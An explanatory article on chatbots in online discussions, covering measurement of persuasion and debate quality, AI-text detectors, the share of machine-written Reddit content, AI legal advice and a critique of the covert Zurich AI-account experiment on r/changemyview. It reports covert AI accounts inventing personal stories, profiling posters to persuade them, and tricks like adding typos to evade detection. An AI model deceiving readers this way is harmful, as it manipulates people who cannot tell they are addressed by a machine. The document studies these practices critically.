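# Chatbots in online discussions: effects on opinion and on the quality of debate

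## How chatbots enter online discussions and how their effects are measured

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to a message. People mostly use chatbots in private, but chatbots now also write publicly in comment threads on Reddit, X (formerly Twitter), the Chinese platform Weibo and other sites, where people read their comments next to everyone else's and often answer them. Researchers study whether these chatbots change people's opinions and whether they make the discussion better or worse.

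In a hypothetical thread on a city forum, Maya proposes closing the centre to cars and writes that shops in other cities earned more after similar closures. Tomas doubts it and tags a chatbot, which replies under Maya's post with sales figures. Further down, the platform's own chatbot, with an "AI" label beside its name, comments unprompted that quiet streets are good for children. Then an account called harbour_dad writes that the last street closure put his bakery out of business. Both the father and the bakery are invented, and someone has set up a program to write and post the account's comments. Finally, Ines has an objection about bus routes but struggles to word it, so she has a chatbot draft the comment, changes one sentence and posts it under her own name.

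All of this happens on real platforms. Tomas used a summoned chatbot. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that millions of people do the same each week with Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. The platform's chatbot is an uninvited chatbot, which is openly labelled but posts without being asked. The harbour_dad account is a covert AI account, which presents machine-written comments as a person's own. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a discontinued experiment in which 34 such accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. Ines's comment is harder to classify because the objection is hers but most of the wording is not, and her readers cannot tell. The most important difference between these cases is probably what readers know. They can discount a labelled chatbot if they want to, but harbour_dad's readers weigh a personal loss without knowing that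 it never happened.

### How an LLM writes a reply

The operator's software assembles a text for the model that contains an instruction such as "reply politely and briefly", the original post, the comments so far and perhaps some details about the person it is answering. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. This procedure does not check claims against outside sources unless the operator has connected the model to a search tool, and it can produce a phrase like "when I lost my bakery" even though no such event happened.

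The software can also let the model choose whom to answer. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) simulated Reddit threads this way in *AI-human hybrid conversations*. In each round, one AI agent (an LLM that software lets act over several steps) received the whole thread, chose to reply to the post or an earlier comment, and wrote one comment, which became part of the thread for the next round.

The bots of the 2010s relied on rigid scripts, manual scheduling and repetition, with many accounts pushing the same message to make it look popular (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*). This also made the accounts easier to detect, because detection software looks for accounts that behave too much alike. A scripted bot could react to a keyword but could hardly respond to the point someone had just made. An LLM can respond to that point in different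 words each time, so one operator can run many accounts whose comments have little text in common. The older campaigns also had trouble reaching people. In the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied heavily on human labour, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and Schroeder and colleagues report no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Language-model bots were posting in public forums well before ChatGPT. In autumn 2020, an account named thegentlemetre spent more than a week on r/AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users, posting about once a minute. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), the pace made a writer named Philip Winston suspicious, another user noticed that the style matched an app built on OpenAI's GPT-3, and the app's developer confirmed it. By then the account had answered a question for people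 who had once been suicidal, crediting its parents and teachers with keeping it alive. That comment had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies.

The second early case was deliberate and much larger. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning specialist with a YouTube channel, trained a model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) reported that ten of Kilcher's bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods in 2022, about a tenth of the board's posts in that time. Some users suspected a government agent or a team. The bots' empty posts eventually exposed them, and after Kilcher took them down, users kept accusing one another of being bots. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent.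 Kilcher responded by asking for one concrete example of harm. The stunt had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the bots had caused harm.

### Measuring opinion

Persuasion experiments usually measure opinions by asking people directly. In the first experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral and non-political. The effect is the difference between the groups' average agreement after the conversation, in percentage points.

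Suppose eight people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" before and after a chat. Four argue with a chatbot that favours the closure. Their ratings start at 20, 40, 48 and 60, an average of 42, and end at 30, 50, 60 and 72, an average of 53. The other four chat with a chatbot about cooking. Their ratings also start at an average of 42, and end at 20, 40, 52 and 64, an average of 44. The shift is 53 − 44 = 9 percentage points. Reporting the full rise of 11 in the first group would be wrong, because people's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice, and the cooking group's average rose by 2 without any persuasion.

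An average shift of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that a few people moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. It is not the percentage of people who changed sides. Ratings taken just after the conversation also don't measure how long the change lasts.

Agreement is also a limited measure because a shift towards the chatbot's position is an improvement only if that position is right. For factual questions, researchers can therefore measure belief accuracy, or how well people's beliefs match the facts. Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, show why such a test needs true statements as well as false ones. They had 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany judge the accuracy of social media posts, some with comments calling the post false. Those comments lowered belief in false news, but they also lowered belief in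 true news when the comment was mistaken. A study with only false posts would have missed this second effect.

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, users give a "delta" to comments that changed their view. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a comparison of human and machine-written arguments, uses comments with a delta as its sample of opinion-changing human comments. Deltas are useful because users give them without being prompted by a questionnaire. But a small concession counts as much as a reversal, and readers who change their minds without saying so are missed.

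### Measuring debate quality

Debate quality has no single scale. Its simplest part is participation, which covers how many people write, how much they write, and how evenly the comments are spread among them. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, measure evenness with normalized entropy. The formula takes each person's share *p* of the comments, adds up −*p* log *p* over everyone, and divides by the logarithm of the group's size. If five people write four comments each, the score is 1. If one person writes 16 and the other four write one each, the score is 0.48.

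Counting the replies people receive shows whether anyone answers them. Researchers have to count human and chatbot replies separately, because a chatbot that answers everybody reduces the share of unanswered posters to zero even if the people in the thread have stopped talking to each other.

Many studies use semantic similarity to measure the range of arguments in a discussion. Software turns each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores the similarity of every pair of comments, where a score near 1 means nearly the same content, and averages the scores. Chakraborty and colleagues measured an average of 0.225 over the first 15 comments of human Reddit threads. A wider range of ideas lowers the average, but so does wandering off the subject, so the average is a rough guide to how many arguments a thread contains.

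Toxicity, meaning rude or hostile language, is the measure with the most serious known fault. Researchers have mostly measured it with Perspective, a Google service that scores comments automatically and shuts down at the end of 2026. LLMs are the obvious replacement. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared LLMs with human raters on 1.25 million news comments and found that the LLMs treat the word "you" as a sign of hostility. Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but did not flag the same sentence when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

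The error matters because people say "you" more often the deeper they are in an exchange. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels. If a chatbot got people to reply to one another more, an LLM labeller could therefore rate the thread as more toxic even if nobody had become ruder.

Finally, researchers ask participants whether the comments were informative, whether they felt heard, and whether they would take part again. These ratings capture things that counts miss, and the two can conflict. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, an AI tool that suggested opening lines made participation more even, but participants rated the comments as less informative and of lower quality than the control group did. Whether the discussion improved depends on which of these results a reader cares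 about, and averaging them would hide the conflict.

### What each kind of study can establish

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants encounter the chatbot. With enough people, this gives both groups about the same mix of ages, politics, temperaments and other traits, including ones nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the chatbot or from chance, and statistical tests estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. What the difference shows also depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat too, so the comparison isolates the effect of the persuasion. In Stoeckel and colleagues' experiments, the control posts had no comments, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a correction from the effect of any comment section.

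A laboratory experiment, which today usually means an online survey or a discussion site that the researchers built, offers the most control because researchers know exactly who read what and can ask about opinions before and after. However, participants give the posts more attention than they normally would. Stoeckel and colleagues asked people to imagine that the posts had come up in their feed, and then everyone had to judge them, whereas most people on a real platform scroll past. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* notes that many survey experiments find that corrections improve belief accuracy, but also cites an observational study in which users ignored 73% of corrections on Twitter. A laboratory effect is best read as the effect on somebody who actually reads the comment.

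Field experiments also use random assignment, but on a real platform, where people behave as they normally do. They can establish that a reply caused a change in behaviour there, but seldom what anyone thought, since researchers mostly see posts, shares and likes. Consent is also a problem, because telling people about the experiment changes their behaviour, and not telling them invites the objection that Oakden-Rayner made to Kilcher.

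Observational studies record what happened without intervening. They are the only way to learn how people use chatbots at full scale, but they are weak evidence about causes because users choose when to bring a chatbot in. *@GrokSet* (2026), for example, compares Grok's posts with people's posts. Overall averages mean little in this comparison because quiet and viral threads have such different audiences. Within the same thread, the study found that Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer direct replies than human posts. Comparing posts this way removes differences between threads, but not differences in the kind of question that people hand to a chatbot. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, accordingly calls the link between AI corrections and milder social responses an association.

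### The person answered, the bystanders and the later comments

When a chatbot replies to Maya, it may affect Maya, the people who read the exchange without taking part (bystanders), and whatever anyone writes next. An effect on one is little evidence of an effect on the others, as research on public corrections shows. Bode and Vraga (2021) point out that a correction works on those who witness it as well as on those who receive it, and Stoeckel and colleagues' readers did believe false posts less after seeing one. But the people being corrected can react quite differently. In a Twitter field experiment, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied to 2,000 users who had shared false political news, with links to fact-checking sites. Afterwards those users' retweets were lower in quality, more partisan and more toxic, though their original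 tweets did not change significantly. These results are compatible, but a study of either group alone would have given an incomplete answer. In both cases the corrections appeared to come from other users, so the results may not apply to a labelled chatbot.

Bystanders usually outnumber the person a chatbot replies to, so a small effect on each of them can add up to more than a large effect on that person. Bystanders also decide whether to speak up themselves. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that challenges hateful posts and found that it could encourage bystanders to join in, or act as a substitute so that they didn't have to.

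Møller and colleagues found that once AI text had entered a thread, the quality of the conversation that followed declined, even among people who were not using the AI tools. If the researchers had randomly assigned the tools to individuals within a thread, control participants would also have read and answered AI-assisted comments, and the comparison would have understated the effect. They therefore assigned whole groups of five instead. This design leaves fewer independent cases, because people in the same thread influence each other. Chakraborty and colleagues had 221 students in their experiment with human participants, but only nine threads, three for each version of the discussion.

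## Machine-written comments and AI advice on Reddit

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, where one user starts a thread with a post and others comment underneath. Users who paste in text from a chatbot don't have to say so. Researchers therefore use detectors, programs that score how machine-like a text is, to estimate how much of Reddit is machine-written. Most estimates for comments are in the low single-digit percentages. When the share is that small, human-written comments flagged by mistake can make up a large part of what a detector finds.

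### How detectors work

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that relies on token probabilities, which LLMs also use to write. It runs a small language model over a comment and, at each position, compares the log-probability of the actual token with the average log-probability under the model.

Suppose the model gives one possible token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39, so the expected value is 0.5 × (−0.69) + 0.5 × (−1.39) = −1.04. A writer who picks the likeliest token lands 0.35 above that value, and a writer who picks either of the others lands 0.35 below it. The detector adds up these differences over the whole comment and divides by their expected spread:

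*d* = Σ(log *p*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / √(Σ *v*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the mean and variance of the log-probability at that position. A high score means the writer kept choosing likely tokens, which LLMs do more consistently than people. But people can also score high, for example when they repeat themselves.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and Originality.ai use trained classifiers instead. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero on 495 passages that known authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly every passage that an LLM had written from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which the LLM had imitated a particular author.

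Those passages were about 500 words long, and most Reddit comments are much shorter. According to the Chicago Booth business school, the same three tools are less accurate on passages under 50 words. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit material by having four LLMs write posts and replies to match real ones. Fast-DetectGPT gave the machine-written post a higher score than the human one in 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the LLM. Guessing would give 50%. For replies, the figure was 79% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 55% to 66% with the other three models. A second detector, Binoculars, scored 70% to 94% on replies.

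### Why small shares are hard to measure

Suppose a subreddit has 10,000 comments, of which 200 are machine-written. A detector catches 80% of those, or 160. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 comments written by people, or 98. Only 62% of its 258 flags are therefore correct, and a moderator who removed every flagged comment would delete 98 that people wrote. If 2,000 of the 10,000 comments were machine-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

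Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total. Let π be the true share of machine-written comments, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human comments that it wrongly flags. The flagged share *q* is then *s*π + *f*(1 − π), which gives:

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02, which is the correct 2%. The formula gives the share of comments that are machine-written but does not identify which ones they are.

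The result depends heavily on *f*, the share of human comments that the detector wrongly flags. The same 258 flags would give an estimate of 2.6% if the researchers assumed that *f* was 0.5%, and 0.7% if they assumed 2%. Measuring *f* this precisely takes thousands of texts that are certainly human. Even with zero mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 passages, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

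The rate also varies between writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. Some of those posts may have been machine-written. But if two subreddits attract different kinds of writers, a gap of that size could easily be mistaken for a difference in chatbot use.

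People wrote nearly all text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so when a detector flags any of it as AI-generated, the flag is almost always a mistake. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of web pages, the raw detector count for those years was substantially higher than the corrected estimate. After correction, about one in four pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated text, far more than any estimate for Reddit comments.

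### How much of Reddit is machine-written

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments and 4 million posts from 2022 to 2024 in 51 of the 1,000 subreddits with the most subscribers. To limit false positives, they scored only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million comments, and counted a comment as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT put the probability at 99% or more.

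The share was small in most places and varied by type of community. The table gives the highest share that La Cava and colleagues found in any one month.

| Type of community | Highest monthly share | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.3% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 3.1% | r/funny, May 2023 |
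| Discussion | 1.3% | r/politics, September 2023 |

Discussion forums, including r/changemyview and r/politics, had the lowest shares throughout. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go there to express their own views and have little reason to let a chatbot do it. Forums on the most sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, also had very low shares.

These figures are probably too low overall, since lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate, but the r/teenagers figure may be too high. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out, many of them unpunctuated and repetitive. La Cava and colleagues attribute these comments to older text generators, but comments by teenagers typing the same phrase over and over would score much the same on this detector.

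About 2% of active users wrote all the flagged comments, and typically only about a fifth of those users' comments were flagged. These users look more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than fully automated accounts, although the detector surely missed some comments. In an earlier study, Sun and colleagues used a different detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from almost the same period and estimated that 2.5% were AI-generated.

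Pangram, which makes one of the detectors that Epoch AI tested, has more recent figures. Its browser extension scanned 1,002,627 items on five platforms, according to PPC Land. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 3% of Reddit items between 50 and 250 words were fully AI-generated in April to June 2026, as were 13% of longer ones. Replies were 98% human-written, so most of the AI text was in posts that start threads.

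Pangram has a commercial interest in these numbers, which cover only what users of its extension saw and agreed to share. Its chief executive, Max Spero, said in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the true share is probably higher, because people who install a detector tend to avoid AI content. Spero also estimated that Pangram wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. If that rate holds for short replies, false flags hardly affect the 2% figure.

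There is less evidence on political forums. Hackenburg and colleagues write that AI produces a growing share of posts there too, but the Pangram figures combine all subjects on Reddit, and La Cava and colleagues' data on r/politics end in 2024.

### Whether people still ask and answer each other

Chatbots could also take over Reddit's question-and-answer forums, either because people ask ChatGPT instead of strangers or because chatbots write the strangers' answers. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 informational subreddits, such as r/techsupport and r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute for other users. Posting in the informational group rose 5.1% relative to the hobby group in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

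Earlier studies had reported falls of 8% to 25% on Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow. To see how such results could arise, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. They still found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different types of subreddit were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Subreddits for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby group after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years.

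Machine-written posts could have replaced human ones even though the numbers stayed steady, so Ibrahim and Zaki compared detector scores from 2021–22 with scores from 2024–25. They measured how much a group's average score changed compared with the hobby group's, which cancels out any constant bias in the detector. They didn't label any single text as AI.

The informational group's average score for posts rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby group's. Posts written by GPT-4o scored 2.48 higher on average than human posts, so the rise corresponds to an increase of about 2.1 percentage points (0.053 / 2.48) in the share of machine-written posts. The same calculation with GLM-5.2, the hardest of the four models to detect, gives 3.4 points. There was no such rise for comments, where Binoculars gave a change of −0.5 points, with a margin of error from −3.0 to +2.2.

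This is good evidence that chatbots haven't taken over the answers in help forums in particular. It doesn't show how many comments are machine-written, because an equal rise in r/legaladvice and r/knitting would cancel out. Neither detector could reliably recognise comments by two of the four models, so answers from those models could have increased unnoticed.

### How readers respond to machine-written comments

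Readers don't seem to vote against machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the votes on comments flagged as machine-written with the votes on unflagged comments from the same subreddit and month. In 76 of 102 comparisons there was no consistent difference, and in 25 of the other 26 the flagged comments did better. Ten of the 26 were in r/relationship_advice. In random pairs of one flagged and one unflagged comment there, the flagged one had the higher score 28 percentage points more often than the lower.

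This doesn't mean that readers prefer machine writing. Flagged comments were longer, averaging 419 words against 253 in discussion forums, and the comparison didn't adjust for length, topic or the author's popularity. Another seven of the 26 cases were in r/teenagers and went back to April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they may include comments written by people.

In discussion forums, the flagged comments also contained more factual knowledge and admiration than other comments, but less conflict, less emotional support and fewer references to shared experience. A thread with many such comments might therefore be more polite and less personal.

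Most readers probably can't tell which comments are machine-written. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge news texts by humans and six LLMs, and they could not reliably tell them apart. Experience with LLMs helps a great deal, however. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) identified five people who often wrote with LLMs and were very good at recognising their output. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. People who rarely used LLMs did badly but were still confident in their judgments.

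Both studies used articles, and a Reddit reply gives a reader fewer clues about who wrote it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained LLMs to imitate real users, and human judges found Reddit replies much harder to tell apart than chat messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the human judges in most of the tests. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists typos and run-on sentences among the clues in explanations of who wrote a Reddit comment. An operator could easily ask an LLM to add those.

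Whole threads offer other clues. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real Reddit discussions with LLM-generated ones. Their accuracy improved as the discussions got longer, up to eight comments, and then declined. Participants often remarked that the AI users agreed with each other too much, a clue that appears only when a thread contains several AI comments. Participants in all these studies also knew they were looking for AI, whereas ordinary readers aren't looking for it. Some of the 34 covert accounts on r/changemyview stayed active until the researchers themselves disclosed the experiment.

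### AI legal advice on Reddit

Some users say openly that they have asked a chatbot, and their posts show how much they rely on its answers. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) searched three legal subreddits and three about AI for first-person accounts of using AI on a real legal problem. They kept 153 of 10,289 candidate posts from between January 2023 and January 2026, and those 153 had drawn 5,341 comments and replies.

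In 77% of these accounts, the AI had drafted a document such as a demand letter or a court filing. Most of these users lacked the training to judge whether a draft was legally correct, so they judged it by whether it looked professional and specific and seemed likely to work. Such drafts sometimes worked. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the relevant law. The letter's appearance may have mattered more than its legal argument.

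Only 17.3% of the posts reported checking the advice independently, by asking another model, looking at an authoritative source or consulting a professional. Fifteen posts described comparing several LLMs, and one user had them "argue with each other" to find mistakes. Such comparisons can expose an invented citation, but models can also make the same error. In 30 threads (19.6%), the user brought the AI's advice to Reddit while there was still time to act on the replies, but most posts mentioned neither kind of check.

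Some of the errors were serious. About 13% of the posts described incorrect or invented law or citations. A lawyer reported that GPT-4 had made up nine of the ten cases cited in a motion, and another user nearly failed to serve a defendant because the AI had invented a court address.

The response depended on where people posted. In the legal subreddits, 66% of human replies discussed the substance of the case, and sceptical replies outnumbered supportive ones 26 to 4. In the AI subreddits, only 11% discussed the substance, and supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones 579 to 399. Another 381 replies there questioned whether the post was genuine, compared with one in the legal subreddits. Posts in the legal subreddits therefore received more useful scrutiny, but far fewer replies, 2.5 on average against 38.4 in the AI subreddits.

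Owens and colleagues also found that replies became more supportive of AI advice, from 0.77 supportive replies for every sceptical one in 2023 to 1.83 in 2025–26. However, the 20 most-discussed posts received 82.5% of all replies, so a few popular threads could account for much of this change.

The sample can't show how good the advice was. Accounts of success outnumbered accounts of harm by about 20 to 1, but people who won a dispute have more reason to write about it, some posts may have been advertising, and nobody verified the outcomes. The 17.3% is not the share of all users who check AI legal advice, because some posters may have checked without mentioning it, and people who followed a chatbot's advice and never posted aren't in the sample. The study also doesn't show whether asking Reddit protected anyone from a mistake, because it didn't compare users who asked with similar users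 who didn't.

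## The covert AI accounts on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. The team wanted to know whether an LLM could change minds in ordinary arguments, among people who didn't know they were in a study. It reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. After a public outcry, the researchers, who have stayed anonymous, decided not to publish. Only an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, and an archive of the comments remain. The accounts were clearly persuasive, but the three-to-six-fold figure is much less certain.

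### What a delta records

r/changemyview has about 3.8 million members and strict rules. A comment that replies directly to a post must challenge at least part of the poster's opinion, while replies further down may agree with it or take up somebody else's point. Either kind can earn a delta, the forum's mark for a comment that changed the poster's view.

The Zurich abstract includes an example. A user had argued that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. One commenter answered that unequal pay would breed resentment among colleagues, and the user gave a delta for raising factors they had ignored. Another commenter attacked market thinking without success, then suggested raising pay for all teachers, and also received a delta. The two deltas count equally, although the user acknowledged a drawback with the first and came close to accepting a different policy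 with the second. Nobody checks a week later whether the user still holds the new view, and on a forum devoted to open-mindedness a delta may partly be a courtesy.

Deltas are rare, but the rate depends on which comments are counted. *I understand your perspective* used threads written before 2016, in which 7,254 of 864,890 comments on social and political posts (0.8%) belonged to an exchange that earned the commenter a delta. The Zurich team counted only direct replies to a post and credited each reply with any delta in the discussion beneath it. Counted this way, the human rate was 2.7%.

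The rule suits human commenters, who can return to a thread and continue arguing. The AI accounts seem to have done so very rarely, since the 1,532 comments in the released archive are spread over 1,515 threads.

### How the accounts wrote their comments

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, connected to a web search tool, first screened each new post and excluded those that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, when the training data of one of the LLMs ended. Software then randomly assigned the remaining posts to three conditions, balanced by topic and reading difficulty.

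In the generic condition, the LLM received only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, it also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in both conditions. For the community-aligned condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

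The software generated sixteen drafts for every post. An LLM judge compared them in pairs, eliminating the loser each time until one draft remained. An account posted it after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, centred on about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before or shortly after it appeared. The experiment therefore tested the whole system, including the selection, and the persuasiveness of a single unselected LLM reply could be quite different.

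The team started with 34 accounts. According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), 21 of them soon received a "shadow ban", which hides an account's comments from everyone else. The other 13 together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that receives about 7,000 a day.

### The reported success rates

The table shows the share of comments that earned a delta and ranks each condition against individual human users. "Regular users" had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

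| Condition | Comments with a delta | 95% interval | Did better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% | 98.7% of regular users, 96.5% of experts |
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% | 99.4% of regular users, 98.2% of experts |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% | 88.9% of regular users, 75.4% of experts |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% | |

The comparisons among the three AI conditions are the most reliable because the team assigned posts to them at random. Personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, but with about 160 posts in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −7 to +10 points. So there is no good evidence that profiling the posters helped, although a moderate benefit is still possible.

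The community-aligned comments did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, with an uncertainty range from just above zero to about 15 points. Training on successful human comments seems to have made the system less persuasive, though the cause may instead be that the community-aligned condition relied on a single LLM, while the other two could choose among drafts from three.

### Deleted posts and conflicting counts

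The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that had since disappeared from the forum. Kevin Munger, a social scientist who runs online field experiments, considers this a fatal flaw. Posts disappeared after the AI had commented, so its comments could have influenced which ones stayed. A poster who enjoyed a persuasive exchange might leave it up, while one who found the replies useless might delete the thread. The AI would then look more persuasive in the remaining posts than it really was. Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that this could explain the entire effect.

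A rough calculation suggests that deletion could account for more than half of the reported advantage, but probably not all of it. If the three conditions were equal in size, their average rate was (16.8% + 18.0% + 9.0%) / 3 = 14.6%, or about 70 deltas on 478 posts. Equal sizes are a reasonable assumption because the published intervals are about as wide as equal groups would produce. Even if none of the 583 missing posts produced a delta, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be 70 / 1,061 = 6.6%, which is still 2.4 times the human rate.

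The 6.6% figure may be too low for the AI. It is unclear from the abstract whether the team also excluded deleted posts when it calculated the human rate. If it did, the fairer comparison is 14.6% for the AI against 2.7% for humans, because both rates were calculated the same way. If it didn't, the right figure for the AI is between 6.6% and 14.6%, depending on how many deltas the deleted posts contained.

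The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a second set of figures, 137 deltas on 1,783 comments.

| What the rate covers | Posts or comments | Deltas | Rate | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that the team kept | 478 | about 70 | 14.6% | 5.4 |
| All posts in the abstract, assuming no deltas on missing ones | 1,061 | about 70 | 6.6% | 2.4 |
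| All comments by the accounts | 1,783 | 137 | 7.7% | 2.8 |

The counts differ partly because the team wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running. The larger total also includes comments on posts that the analysis left out, and probably comments from the shadow-banned accounts, which couldn't earn deltas because other users couldn't see them. *How Far Did They Go?* reports that public records listed 6 to 12 deltas per account, so the 13 surviving accounts could have earned all 137, an average of 10.5 each. If they did, the success rate for comments that people could read was higher than 7.7%.

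These explanations don't settle everything. The released archive has only 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, and no public document accounts for the missing 251.

### Whether human comments were a fair comparison

The team randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI comment but had no group of posts that received a human comment under the same conditions. Instead, it compared the AI comments with whatever comments people happened to post.

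Many of the human comments probably took little effort. Suppose a quarter of them are careful and earn a delta 10% of the time, while the rest are quick remarks that earn one 0.3% of the time. The average is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 0.3% = 2.7%. An AI as persuasive as the careful commenters would then look nearly four times as persuasive as people in general. Munger similarly objects that few users will write as much as an LLM can, and that false first-person stories may well persuade better than the truth.

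The ranking against experts is a partial answer, because people with 30 or more deltas presumably make an effort. They can also choose posts they have something to say about, whereas the AI accounts replied to whatever passed the filter. But the ranking depends on the same disputed rates. About a quarter of the experts had a higher rate than the community-aligned comments, which were at 9%. If the AI's true overall rate was 6.6%, at least that many experts were more persuasive than the AI.

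Speed may also have been an advantage. Someone who replies after 15 minutes may catch the poster still reading, before others have made the obvious objections. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, and were consistent across topics and reading levels. They also found no significant difference between the human success rate during the experiment and in the year before, so an unusually bad period for human commenters probably doesn't explain the gap. The abstract gives no adjusted rates, so readers can't tell how much the adjustment for speed narrowed the gap.

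The filter could also have helped the AI. It excluded posts about recent events, and the experiment began in the month of a US presidential election. If people hold opinions about current politics more firmly than other opinions, the AI had an easier set of posts than human commenters did. The check across topics only partly addresses this, because posts about that week's news and posts about voting systems can both fall under politics.

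Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, also suggest that some of the posters may have been LLMs. This probably made little difference, given how little machine-written text La Cava and colleagues found in discussion forums. Some comments in the human baseline may also have come from a chatbot.

Dönmez and Falenska dealt with the problem of effort differently in *I understand your perspective*. They took 100 posts, each with a human comment that had earned a delta, and had GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, write a competing reply to each post. Three paid raters read each post with both replies and chose the one more likely to change the poster's view. The majority chose the LLM's reply for 83 of the 100 posts.

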